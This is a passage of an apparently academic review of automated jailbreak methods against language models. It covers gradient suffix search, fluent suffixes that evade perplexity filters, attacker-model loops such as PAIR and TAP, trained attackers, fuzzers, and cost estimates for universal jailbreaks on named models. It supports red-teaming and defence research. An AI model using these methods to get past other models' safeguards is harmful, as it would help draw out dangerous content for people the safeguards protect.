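Their results depended heavily on the type of safety training. Models trained to refuse only by imitating sample answers were easy to attack, although they seemed safe when asked directly. Models trained on preferences often resisted even suffixes optimized on them. In one case, two of three suffixes optimized jointly on both versions of Llama 2 drew no harmful replies from either.

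In the newest test of transfer, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to find strings to place before and after the hidden instruction in a prompt injection. They optimized the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and counted an attack as successful only if the assistant carried out the action, such as sending an email. They then tested strings that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B against other models. The strings optimized over many tasks worked 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 22% to 36% on larger Qwen3 models, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

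These are not jailbreak rates, because models are not trained to refuse to send emails as such. The commercial models also date from 2025, and their developers have since released successors. Still, Meade and colleagues found much the same two years earlier with different models. A suffix may work on close relatives of the model it came from, but it usually fails on others.

### Strings without a readable strategy

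A typical GCG suffix is a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. The loss contains no term for meaning, so the search keeps a token if it makes the target opening more likely, whether or not a reader could see why. The suffix therefore fits badly among families such as impersonation or persuasion, and a tester who finds a strategy in it may be seeing a pattern that isn't there. There are occasional exceptions, such as a string in which Hofer and colleagues noticed a fragment resembling a promise to carry out the hidden instruction.

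The strings may still have something in common inside the model. Ball and colleagues looked for it using the "refusal direction", an earlier discovery about how models represent harmful requests. Researchers record a model's internal activity as a list of numbers while it processes harmful requests and harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages:

v = average activity (harmful) − average activity (harmless).

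Adding v to the model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting v makes it refuse less. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix pushes the activity away from this direction:

push = (activity without suffix) · v − (activity with suffix) · v.

On all four models, suffixes with a stronger push transferred to more requests. The push and two other measures of internal activity together explained between 19% and 69% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred, depending on the model, while similarity of meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5%. When Ball and colleagues added the push to the loss so that the search favoured it, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. This is some evidence that the push causes success and doesn't just correlate with it, but the gain is small and other settings made the attack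 worse.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports a related pattern in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. GCG suffixes take up an unusually large share of the attention in the last few tokens before the reply, and the request itself loses influence. This effect is stronger for more universal suffixes.

So suffixes that look unrelated as text may belong to the same family if we classify them by what happens inside the model. This weakens the case for premise 3, that some of what search finds lies outside the families, because it suggests that the problem is partly the choice of families. But such a scheme is hard to use, because a tester would need the model's weights to assign a suffix to its family. The evidence for it also comes from suffixes made by one algorithm.

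### The perplexity filter

Unreadable suffixes seemed to have an easy fix, a filter based on perplexity. This measure summarizes how surprising the tokens of a text are to a language model on average:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. Ordinary writing has low perplexity and a jumble of fragments has extremely high perplexity, so a filter can reject any prompt above a threshold.

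Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in their harmful test set. The filter caught every GCG attack on four of five open models and missed about 1% on the fifth. It also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% in a version that checks the text in short windows. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to refuse outright and suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks.

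Jain and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the perplexity filter and adds perplexity to the loss, so that the search has to find strings that are both effective and natural. GCG could not find such strings. As the weight on perplexity grew, the attack became less successful than making the request without a suffix. In image research, however, attackers had usually got past similar detectors, and Jain and colleagues left open whether text was safer or the search algorithms were just not good enough yet.

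The search algorithm was the problem. GCG edits a string of fixed length, and a change near the start of a sentence can spoil everything after it. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model does, and scores each new token for how natural it is at that point and for its effect on the loss. Grammar leaves almost no choice in some places, but where many words would fit, the search can pick one that helps the attack. The table below gives the results on Vicuna for requests not used in the search, with a threshold that flags 10% of normal prompts.

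| Method | Perplexity of suffix | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with perplexity in the loss | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Normal user prompts had a median perplexity of 126, so the AutoDAN suffixes were more predictable than most of them. The filter would have had to flag over 90% of normal prompts to bring the suffixes' success rate below 60%. The success rates are somewhat inflated because Zhu and colleagues counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as a success. Their own check found that this overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%. The inflation does not affect the contrast between the last two columns.

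A more recent method, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), produces fluent text without gradients. It keeps the token-forcing loss and still takes the best candidate, but a second language model proposes the replacement tokens. That model can fill a gap using the words on both sides, so its proposals tend to fit. On four open models, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success to zero but made no difference to the new method, which succeeded on 71% to 100% of requests. The test used only 48 requests and compressed versions of the models. GCG scored 0% on the compressed Llama 3 8B and 25% on the full version, so compression may have handicapped it.

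*FLRT* (2024) found that a search set to minimize perplexity can produce strings that a model rates as fluent but people find nonsensical. Even so, the perplexity filter is a fairly clean test of a fix aimed at one surface feature. It worked against the suffixes that existed when its designers built it, but stopped working when researchers changed how the search generated text and kept the loss essentially the same. This is some evidence for premise 4, which holds that fixes aimed at listed families leave other attacks working.

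It supports premise 3 less clearly. Zhu and colleagues gave AutoDAN no examples of jailbreaks, but many of its fluent suffixes used strategies that people had already found by hand, such as moving the request into a fictional setting or another language, or burying it in detailed formatting instructions. They illustrate this with selected examples and don't count how many suffixes fit. If the pattern is general, though, a fluency filter moves searches away from suffixes that families based on meaning can't classify and toward ones they can.

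A filter can also check the model's output for harmful content, which an attacker cannot give up as easily as a gibberish suffix. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), an output classifier blocked between 52% and 56% of attacks, whether their suffixes were gibberish or natural text.

### Cost, access and reliability

Jain and colleagues put the original attack at 513,000 model evaluations across two models, five or six orders of magnitude more than a typical attack on an image classifier. Hofer and colleagues needed about an hour and a half on a high-end data-centre GPU for one search, and about 22 hours to search for a string that works across 18 training tasks. A determined attacker can run searches this long, but they are more of a burden for testers, who may have to repeat them for hundreds of requests on every new model.

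GCG also needs gradients, and therefore the weights, but it is not clear how much the gradients contribute. Hofer and colleagues tested a version that proposes replacement tokens at random but is otherwise the same. It succeeded about 33% of the time on the two groups of tasks they tried, compared with 25% with gradients. Turbal and colleagues' method doesn't use gradients either. Both variants still need the loss, so an attacker without the weights would need a service that reveals token probabilities.

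Results vary widely between studies. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, using requests from the same benchmark, and they range from 23.7% to 88%. Some of the spread probably comes from randomness in the search and some from how each study judges success. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report that GCG succeeded 93.3% of the time on a very small Qwen model when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies.

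Tan and colleagues also tried GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, and the attack succeeded on 4.0% of the harmful requests. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but the three models they compared differ in many ways besides size, including who trained them and when. Each search tested only 20,000 candidates, less than a tenth of the standard number, so a full search might succeed more often.

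Gradient search supports premise 1 most strongly for small open models, where it matters least because their owners could remove the safety training anyway. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack successfully against one published defence, but in 2025 they still judged such attacks unreliable because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. They recommend methods that work directly on text.

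## Attacker models and fuzzers

Searches that work directly on text, the kind Nasr and colleagues recommend, need only the target's replies, so anyone who can send messages to a model can run one. The prompts they produce are also readable. Gradient searches use the target's weights to suggest changes, but text searches have to get suggestions from another source, such as existing human-written prompts, a fixed set of editing operations, or what another language model learned in training. That source strongly affects how far the search can move away from known attacks.

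### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an early version of the loop in which an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and tries again. The attacker model starts with a harmful request and instructions for disguising it. With each new prompt, it includes a short note on how that prompt improves on the previous one. If the judge, usually a third model, finds that the attack failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict before it writes another prompt.

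In PAIR, the attacker model's context includes all its earlier attempts in the same stream, while the target receives each candidate as a new conversation. With the standard settings, PAIR runs 30 separate streams of up to three rounds each, so it sends at most 90 queries per request.

In a made-up example, a search runs three streams one after the other, with up to three queries each. A judge scores each attempt from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as success. The first stream scores 1, 1 and 2. The second scores 3, 6 and 10, so the search stops after six of its nine possible queries, without starting the third stream.

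The second stream works as the name Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) describes, with each reply helping to improve the next prompt. But Chao and colleagues found that success was most likely on the first or second query of a stream, and that in streams of more than 50 rounds the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. PAIR's strength therefore seems to come more from writing many new opening prompts than from revising them.

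PAIR's original figures are now mainly of historical interest. It succeeded on 88% of requests with Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. A success on Vicuna took ten queries on average, 34 seconds and about three cents, whereas a standard GCG search takes 256,000 tests. The perplexity filter stopped nearly all GCG suffixes but cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, it had a larger effect, cutting the rate from 51% to 17%.

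The attacks PAIR finds depend heavily on its instructions. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions, built around role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. In separate tests on Vicuna, role-play alone produced 82 successes, compared with 88 for all three together. In another test, removing the example attacks from the instructions lowered success from 93% to 76%, and the attacks PAIR then wrote seemed to the researchers more direct and less creative. PAIR can write as many different role-play prompts as the budget allows, but its designers had chosen role-play before the search began.

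### TAP

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. The attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt. An evaluator model removes those that no longer ask for the original information, and the rest go to the target. After scoring the replies, the program keeps the best prompts and revises them in the next round.

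The next table shows a made-up run in which the attacker model writes three revisions of each prompt and the program keeps at most two prompts per round.

| Round | Candidates written | Off-topic, removed | Sent to target | Scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2, 5 | Both |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 6 and 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3, 5, 8, 10 | Search stops |

The search sends ten queries to the target. One on-topic candidate in the last round is never sent because the search has already succeeded. The search also requires 40 other operations: 15 candidates from the attacker model, 15 relevance checks and 10 scores. Published counts usually cover only messages to the target, so they are useful for judging whether a provider might notice the traffic but understate the cost of the search.

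Mehrotra and colleagues used four revisions per prompt, kept ten prompts and allowed ten rounds. If no candidate were off-topic and none succeeded, that would come to

4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340 queries.

Most searches stopped much sooner. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 29 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with about 40. TAP's success rate was 60% on Claude 3 Opus, with an average of 116 queries, and 4% on Llama 2. GPT-4 judged the replies both during the search and in the final count, so a reply it wrongly marked as a success during the search would probably be counted as one in the results. But Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the replies by hand and got similar results.

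They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On GPT-4 Turbo, success fell from 84% to 48% without branching, even with 40 repeated runs to make up for the smaller number of queries. Without the relevance check, success was 72% and the search used more than twice as many queries, partly because off-topic prompts can take all ten places and push out the useful ones. Branching and the relevance check make better use of the attacker model's suggestions but don't give it new ones, so TAP's range of techniques should be much like PAIR's.

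### Reasoning models as attackers

By 2025 a capable attacker model needed much less scaffolding. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as attackers. Each received a harmful goal and one set of instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with something harmless and escalate.

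The overall success rate was 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 harmful requests drew a reply with the maximum harm score at least once. Each request had 360 chances to do so, across 4 attackers, 9 targets and 10 turns. The results for individual models are more informative. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a maximum-harm reply from at least one target for 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximum-harm reply to 90% of requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.9%. When asked directly, no target gave such a reply to more than about 4% of requests.

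Hagendorff and colleagues also labelled the persuasive techniques in the conversations. Flattery and rapport-building appeared in 85% of the attacker models' messages, educational or research framing in 69%, and hypothetical scenarios in 66%. These mostly matched techniques that people had listed in the instructions. The researchers saw little additional creativity, though the models could plan a conversation and adapt it to the replies, which PAIR's attacker could do only in a limited way. Newer models may devise more techniques themselves, and an experiment that didn't list any in the instructions would test this better.

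### A library of strategies

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every request, whereas *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps a record of what worked. Despite its name, it has little in common with the AutoDAN that writes suffixes from left to right. The attacker model starts without a list of strategies and generates its own attempts on 50 practice requests. A program then picks pairs of attempts in which the second scored higher than the first. Another model, the summarizer, compares the two prompts, names and briefly defines the difference, and adds it to a library.

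The program indexes the library by the target's replies. When the target refuses a new request, the program looks up similar earlier replies and finds which changes raised the score most afterwards. If one strategy produced a large gain, the program instructs the attacker model to use it. If several produced moderate gains, the model may combine them. If all the gains were small, the model is instructed to avoid those strategies and try something else.

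The method succeeded on 88.5% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 51.7% for the next best method in the same test, but on only 3.0% of requests to Claude 2. With Llama 3 70B as attacker and summarizer, the search built a library of 56 strategies. With the much smaller Gemma 7B it found 73, and with the smallest Llama 2 chat model as attacker it found 21.

Liu and colleagues then continued the search from that last library with different attackers and targets. The library stayed at 21 strategies against all seven targets when the same Llama 2 model attacked, but grew to between 23 and 35 with other attacker models. The Llama 2 model had apparently exhausted the strategies it could find, and changing the target didn't help. This is fairly direct evidence that the attacker model's knowledge limits the search. Human knowledge also helped, raising success on GPT-4 Turbo to 93.4% when the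 researchers supplied seven strategies from published papers.

Also, a new entry in the library may belong to an existing attack family. Liu and colleagues define a strategy very loosely, as any added text that raises the score. One of their published examples combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. The summarizer gave it a separate name, but it would fall under persuasion in most taxonomies.

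### Training the attacker model

Another way to keep what worked is to change the attacker model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes attacks, a judge scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Several recent attackers use a method that compares attacks on the same request with each other. If attack i receives reward Rᵢ, the training signal is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

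Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks, and two succeed and score 1 while six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write attacks like the two that succeeded.

A successful attack earns the same reward whether it is original or repeats an old trick, so the easiest way for an attacker model to earn more is to keep repeating the trick. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) reports that strict rewards early in training led to this kind of repetition. Its first stage therefore rewards attacks for differing from one another and checks that they still pursue the original request.

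*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) studied the problem in attackers that write a whole multi-turn conversation in advance. SEMA, an attacker trained only for success, broke Llama 3.1 8B on 97.1% of requests within ten attempts, but it had the lowest diversity score of the multi-turn methods in the paper's main comparison. The CoFiBreak attacker earns one bonus for using strategies that are rare among its other attacks on the same request, and another for varying the characters, framing and format. Only attacks that already work reasonably well qualify for the bonuses. Without that condition, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32 in a small test, but success on the first attempt fell from 66.7% to 41.3%, because the attacker could earn bonuses by varying attacks that didn't work.

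CoFiBreak trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, and Song and colleagues then sent its attacks unchanged to other models. The figures below are for one set of 520 requests. A request counted as broken if any of ten attempts worked.

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 86.3% | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| SEMA | 97.1% | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| CoFiBreak | 98.8% | 71.0% | 20.0% |

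On a single attempt, CoFiBreak succeeded 27.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from February 2026 that the attacker never trained against. The trained attacker writes a conversation in about a twentieth of a second. Premise 1, about the supply of successful attacks, therefore looks a good deal stronger here than it did for gradient search. The low figures for GPT-5-mini show that the yield still depends heavily on the target.

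Training can also extend an attacker model to new goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on goals described in ordinary language. A much larger Qwen3 model wrote specific examples of each goal, ways of disguising a request, and the rubric for judging the replies. The trained attacker did better than the untrained one even on goals left out of its training. Separate detectors measured success on those goals.

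But a new goal is a new kind of harm, which is different from a new kind of attack. The disguises came from the larger model's existing knowledge of jailbreaking. The reward also limits the search. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that an attacker trained with an ordinary content-safety classifier might learn only to elicit profanity, because that would be enough to earn the reward, even if the classifier can recognize many other harms.

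### GPTFuzzer

A software fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether any crash it. Many fuzzers keep a pool of useful inputs, called seeds, and mutate them to make new ones. The fuzzer adds a new input to the pool if that input crashes the program or makes it run code that no earlier input reached.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies fuzzing to jailbreaks. Its seeds are 77 templates that people had written and posted online, each with a placeholder for any harmful question. In each round, the program picks a template, has ChatGPT alter it, inserts the question and sends the result to the target model. If a judge counts the reply as a success, the program adds the new template to the pool.

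ChatGPT can alter a template in five ways: writing a new one in a similar style, combining two templates, adding text at the beginning, shortening the template or rephrasing it. Combining templates was the most effective method on its own, and its best template worked against Llama 2 on 47% of questions. With all five methods, the best template worked on 60%.

The choice of seed matters because a program that always mutates its best template may miss a better one elsewhere. One standard rule gives each seed the score

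score = r + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is the seed's average reward, N the number of rounds so far, n the number of times the program has chosen this seed, and c a constant that sets how much to favour neglected seeds. Suppose c is 0.5 and 100 rounds have passed. A seed with an average reward of 0.4 that the program has used 49 times scores 0.61. One with an average of only 0.2 that it has used four times scores 0.88, so it goes next. GPTFuzzer's own rule applies this idea to a family tree of templates, sometimes stopping at an older ancestor and reducing the reward for long lines of descent. It reached the 60% just mentioned, compared with 55% for the simple rule and 37% for choosing at random.

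The most revealing test concerns the seeds. The 77 original templates had failed on 46 of 100 questions when Yu and colleagues tried them on Llama 2. They gave GPTFuzzer up to 500 queries for each of these:

| Starting templates | Questions broken | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| The five best on Llama 2 | 46 of 46 | 22 |
| Only those that had never worked on Llama 2 | 21 of 46 | 359 |

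Good seeds made the search about eight times more efficient, but even seeds that had failed as jailbreaks eventually produced working attacks. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed seeds still contained basic jailbreaking techniques, or that the developers had trained Llama 2 against those particular texts. Either way, blocking a template doesn't block the templates derived from it. The result is weaker evidence that fuzzing discovers new techniques, since every generated template derives from a jailbreak that a person wrote. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the generated templates often share expressions and structures with their seeds, and that finding new attack patterns this way is difficult.

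GPTFuzzer also discards every template that fails, which probably makes this problem worse. A software fuzzer can keep an input just because it reached new code, even if nothing crashed, which rewards exploration. GPTFuzzer would lose a mutation that introduced an unfamiliar technique but needed two more changes to work.

### A judge in place of a crash

The judge's verdict replaces the crash as the signal of success. An operating system can detect a crash without understanding the input, and a tester can usually reproduce it by running the same input again. A judge has to decide whether a text is harmful, answers the original request and contains enough detail to matter, and people disagree about such cases too.

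Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on replies they had labelled by hand. The following table shows some of the results, though the two tests used different replies and standards.

| Judge | Test | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chao and colleagues | 16% | 7% |
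| Llama Guard | Chao and colleagues | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Yu and colleagues | 8% | 8% |
| Small model trained for the task | Yu and colleagues | 3% | 6% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, to judge whether jailbreaks had succeeded. It missed nearly half of the successful ones, but they thought it worse to count a harmless reply as a jailbreak than to miss a real one.

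A judge that is 96% accurate overall can still mislead a search when successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts really work. The best judge in the table would recognize about 94 of them, but at its false positive rate of 2.7%, it would also accept about 270 of the 9,900 failures. Almost three quarters of the attempts it accepted would be failures. The real proportion may be much lower against a target that refuses bluntly, since those refusals are easy to recognize.

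The effect of a judge's error depends on the method. In PAIR, a false success ends the search with a useless prompt. GPTFuzzer adds that prompt to its pool and generates new prompts from it. AutoDAN-Turbo's summarizer may write up a strategy to explain a score increase that was only noise, and a trained attacker learns to produce more of whatever misled the judge. When the judge misses a success, the search abandons a technique that worked.

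### Attacks as programs

The methods so far store an attack as text, but *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) stores it as a short program that turns any request into a prompt. The program consists of primitives, which are single techniques that the search can combine. One primitive might translate the request, another encode it, and a third put it into a role-play. Changing the order of the primitives or their settings produces a different variant.

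To search over these programs, h4rm3l shows a language model 15 examples and asks for 20 new ones. It tests each on five harmful requests and adds those that score above the pool's average. The best-performing version chooses its examples by drawing a random priority for each from the distribution

Beta(λts, λt(1 − s)),

where s is the example's success rate, t the round and λ a constant. The average of this distribution is s, and its spread shrinks as t grows. Weak examples therefore have a fair chance early on, while later rounds favour the strong ones.

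The search produced 15,891 programs against six models, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. Each program was tested on only five requests, so some of these reached 40% by chance. A program with a true success rate of 20% has about a 26% chance of succeeding on two or more of five requests, or at least 40%. The judge was also only 78% accurate, compared with 93% for people. Doumbouya and colleagues retested the ten best programs for each model on 50 requests, and the highest success rate was 94%, on GPT-4o.

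h4rm3l's language can express much more than its search finds. One of its primitives can run any Python code that turns one string into another, so in principle the language covers every attack that consists of transforming a prompt. If that were enough, the search could do without specialized primitives. Doumbouya and colleagues tested this by leaving only two general-purpose ones, the code primitive and one that adds text before or after the request. The full search took ten rounds to bring its 20 best programs against GPT-4o to an average of over 80%. The restricted search was still below 70% after 80 rounds.

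A search can formally cover every possible attack and still depend on the techniques that people have named for it. It can also depend on its starting examples. h4rm3l wrote attacks using Morse code, Pig Latin and a simple letter-shifting cipher, none of which were in those examples. Doumbouya and colleagues think that other encodings in the examples probably led to these attacks. The attacks would ordinarily count as new, but they all belong to the encoding family.

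*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attack family even more explicitly. Every candidate in its search contains one function that scrambles a request and another that recovers it. A language model mutates and combines these functions, and repairs pairs that fail to recover the original text. The templates around them come from a fixed pool. The number of scrambling schemes such a search could write has no obvious limit, but every one of them would be an encoding attack.

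### Counting instances and families

Researchers often report how diverse their attacks are, and most measures of diversity count individual prompts. Xu and colleagues rate PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo as highly diverse because each can produce more than 100 variants for a single goal, and GPTFuzzer as moderately diverse because it can produce 10 to 100. They also note that most jailbreak methods still rely on human-guided strategies and tend to reuse the same patterns. These observations are compatible because a method can produce many variants of a single pattern, such as role-play.

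Another common measure of diversity compares the meaning of prompts by turning each into a list of numbers and calculating how similar the lists are. Song and colleagues found that this measure mostly detects the prompts' subject. With one of the two models they used, prompts that made the same request through different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, while prompts that used the same strategy on different requests averaged 0.35. An attacker that used one strategy on fifty subjects would therefore look more diverse than one that used fifty strategies on one subject. Song and colleagues remove the effect of the subject before they calculate diversity, which makes their scores more useful than most.

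They also count strategies directly, using an existing list of 397 fine-grained techniques. For the same number of successful attacks against three recent commercial models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of these techniques as SEMA. The ten most common techniques made up only about half of all uses. This is good evidence that a trained attacker can cover a wide range of known techniques, as a tester would want.

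The judge can only assign labels from its list, so its results can't show whether the attacker found a technique missing from that list. Song and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in training, where a separate fixed list determines the bonus for rare strategies and can't take in new ones. In their main training run, the judge failed to find any listed strategy in at most 1.17% of attacks. Nearly all the attacks may have been of known kinds, but a judge given a list of strategies will usually find one that fits, even if the technique is new.

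## In what sense the attack space is unbounded

Trained attacker models write jailbreaks so quickly that it is tempting to accept premise 1 and move on. But the key phrase in that premise, "without practical limit", can stand for at least four different claims:

1. There are too many successful strings to list (the strings claim).
2. Known techniques combine in too many ways to test (the combinations claim).
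3. Attackers will never run out of new mechanisms, meaning new ways of getting a model to comply (the mechanisms claim).
4. Any defence falls to an attacker who spends some affordable sum (the cost claim).

They look like steps on one staircase, but none of the first three implies the next.

Suppose a jailbreak works regardless of how its words are capitalized. If it has 30 words, and each can start with a capital or not, there are 2³⁰ versions, or about a billion. That is too many to list by hand, but they all use the same technique, so there are no combinations of techniques to test. Now suppose an attacker has 30 known techniques and can include or leave out each one. That also gives about a billion possibilities. These are different combinations of techniques, but none of them uses a new mechanism.

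An endless supply of new attack mechanisms would not make every defence cheap to break. If the first mechanism cost $100 to find and each later one cost ten times as much as the last, the eighth would cost a billion dollars. The same output filter might also recognize the replies that every new mechanism produces. Conversely, every defence could be cheap to break without an endless supply of mechanisms, if attackers had one known method that nobody could fix.

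The strings claim is enough to make premise 1 true as worded. The rest of the argument depends much more on mechanisms and cost.

### A short list with billions of combinations

The best evidence on combinations comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that began ranking the safeguards of leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built their attacks from 67 primitives. They took most of these from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They usually adapted published prompts instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

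The primitives have four roles. Each of the 23 core strategies carries the harmful request and can work as an attack by itself. The 21 augmentations, such as a persona or an appeal to authority, add pressure. The 17 transforms encode the text or convert it to another medium, and the 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the program sends after the model's first reply.

An attack needs one core strategy. It can include any set of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. Counting "none" as an option for the last two, that makes

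23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 = 6,077,546,496

combinations, or about 6 billion. Some primitives don't fit together, and Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at over 10⁸. Testing 100 million variants on their 360 harmful requests, at a thousand tests a second, would take more than a year for each model. Ten more augmentations would multiply the unrestricted count by 1,024.

So the claim about combinations is true even of a list short enough to read in an afternoon. But a tester can learn something about the combinations by trying a sample of them, as a pollster does with voters.

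### 1,500 variants against four models

Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. An experienced red-teamer then specified another 500, also spread evenly, but with additions that tend to work in practice. The targets were the then-flagship models of four developers. The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. Half stated a harmful purpose, and the other half asked for technical details with little legitimate use.

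Testing every variant on every request would have taken over two million tests, so the team screened the variants in stages. A variant first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. Those that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and a variant counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%).

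| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. When the team checked its automatic judges against 600 human labels, the judges counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the real ones. At that miss rate, a variant that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and narrowly fail to qualify.

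The random results also allow a rough estimate for the whole space. If 6.3% of random variants are universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and the sample is representative, then the valid variants include at least 6 million universal jailbreaks on that model. Both the strings claim and the combinations claim would then hold for Grok 4.5 by a wide margin.

The same 1,500 variants produced no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker has just as many combinations against those models, so the number of combinations can't determine whether a defence fails. The biology results support the same conclusion within a single model. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models, including the two that were weak in other domains. The expert pool contained ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, although Grok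 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains.

Timm and colleagues also found that the success rates of random and expert variants had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of weak model and domain. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover different ones. That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak evidence against new mechanisms, because both pools used the same 67 primitives. FAR.AI's remark in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack is also weak evidence, because its test was made almost entirely of known techniques and could hardly have found anything else.

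### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Such an average counts ten versions of one trick as ten discoveries. In a more careful estimate, Timm and colleagues measure how much two variants have in common:

overlap = primitives in both ÷ primitives in either.

They leave out any primitive that every variant shares. Two variants of four primitives each, with three in common, have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. For k equally good variants, the effective number of distinct ones is then

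k² ÷ (sum of the overlaps between all pairs, including each variant with itself).

Ten variants with nothing in common count as ten. If each pair has an overlap of 0.6, the ten count as 100 ÷ (10 + 90 × 0.6), or about 1.6. By this measure, a large set of jailbreaks can be mostly repetition.

With this correction, one universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, if the attacker screens variants cheaply before testing them in full. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found no universal jailbreaks. Without the screening, the costs are several times higher. The ranking of the models is the same in every version the team tried.

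The figure of over $14,000 works differently, because it starts from a search that found nothing. If 0.3% of variants were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Finding none in 1,000 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of variants are universal jailbreaks. In a pool of 100 million, that could still mean as many as 300,000 successful variants, or none. The result puts an upper limit on how often a random search of this pool would find one, and the $14,000 is the price of such a search.

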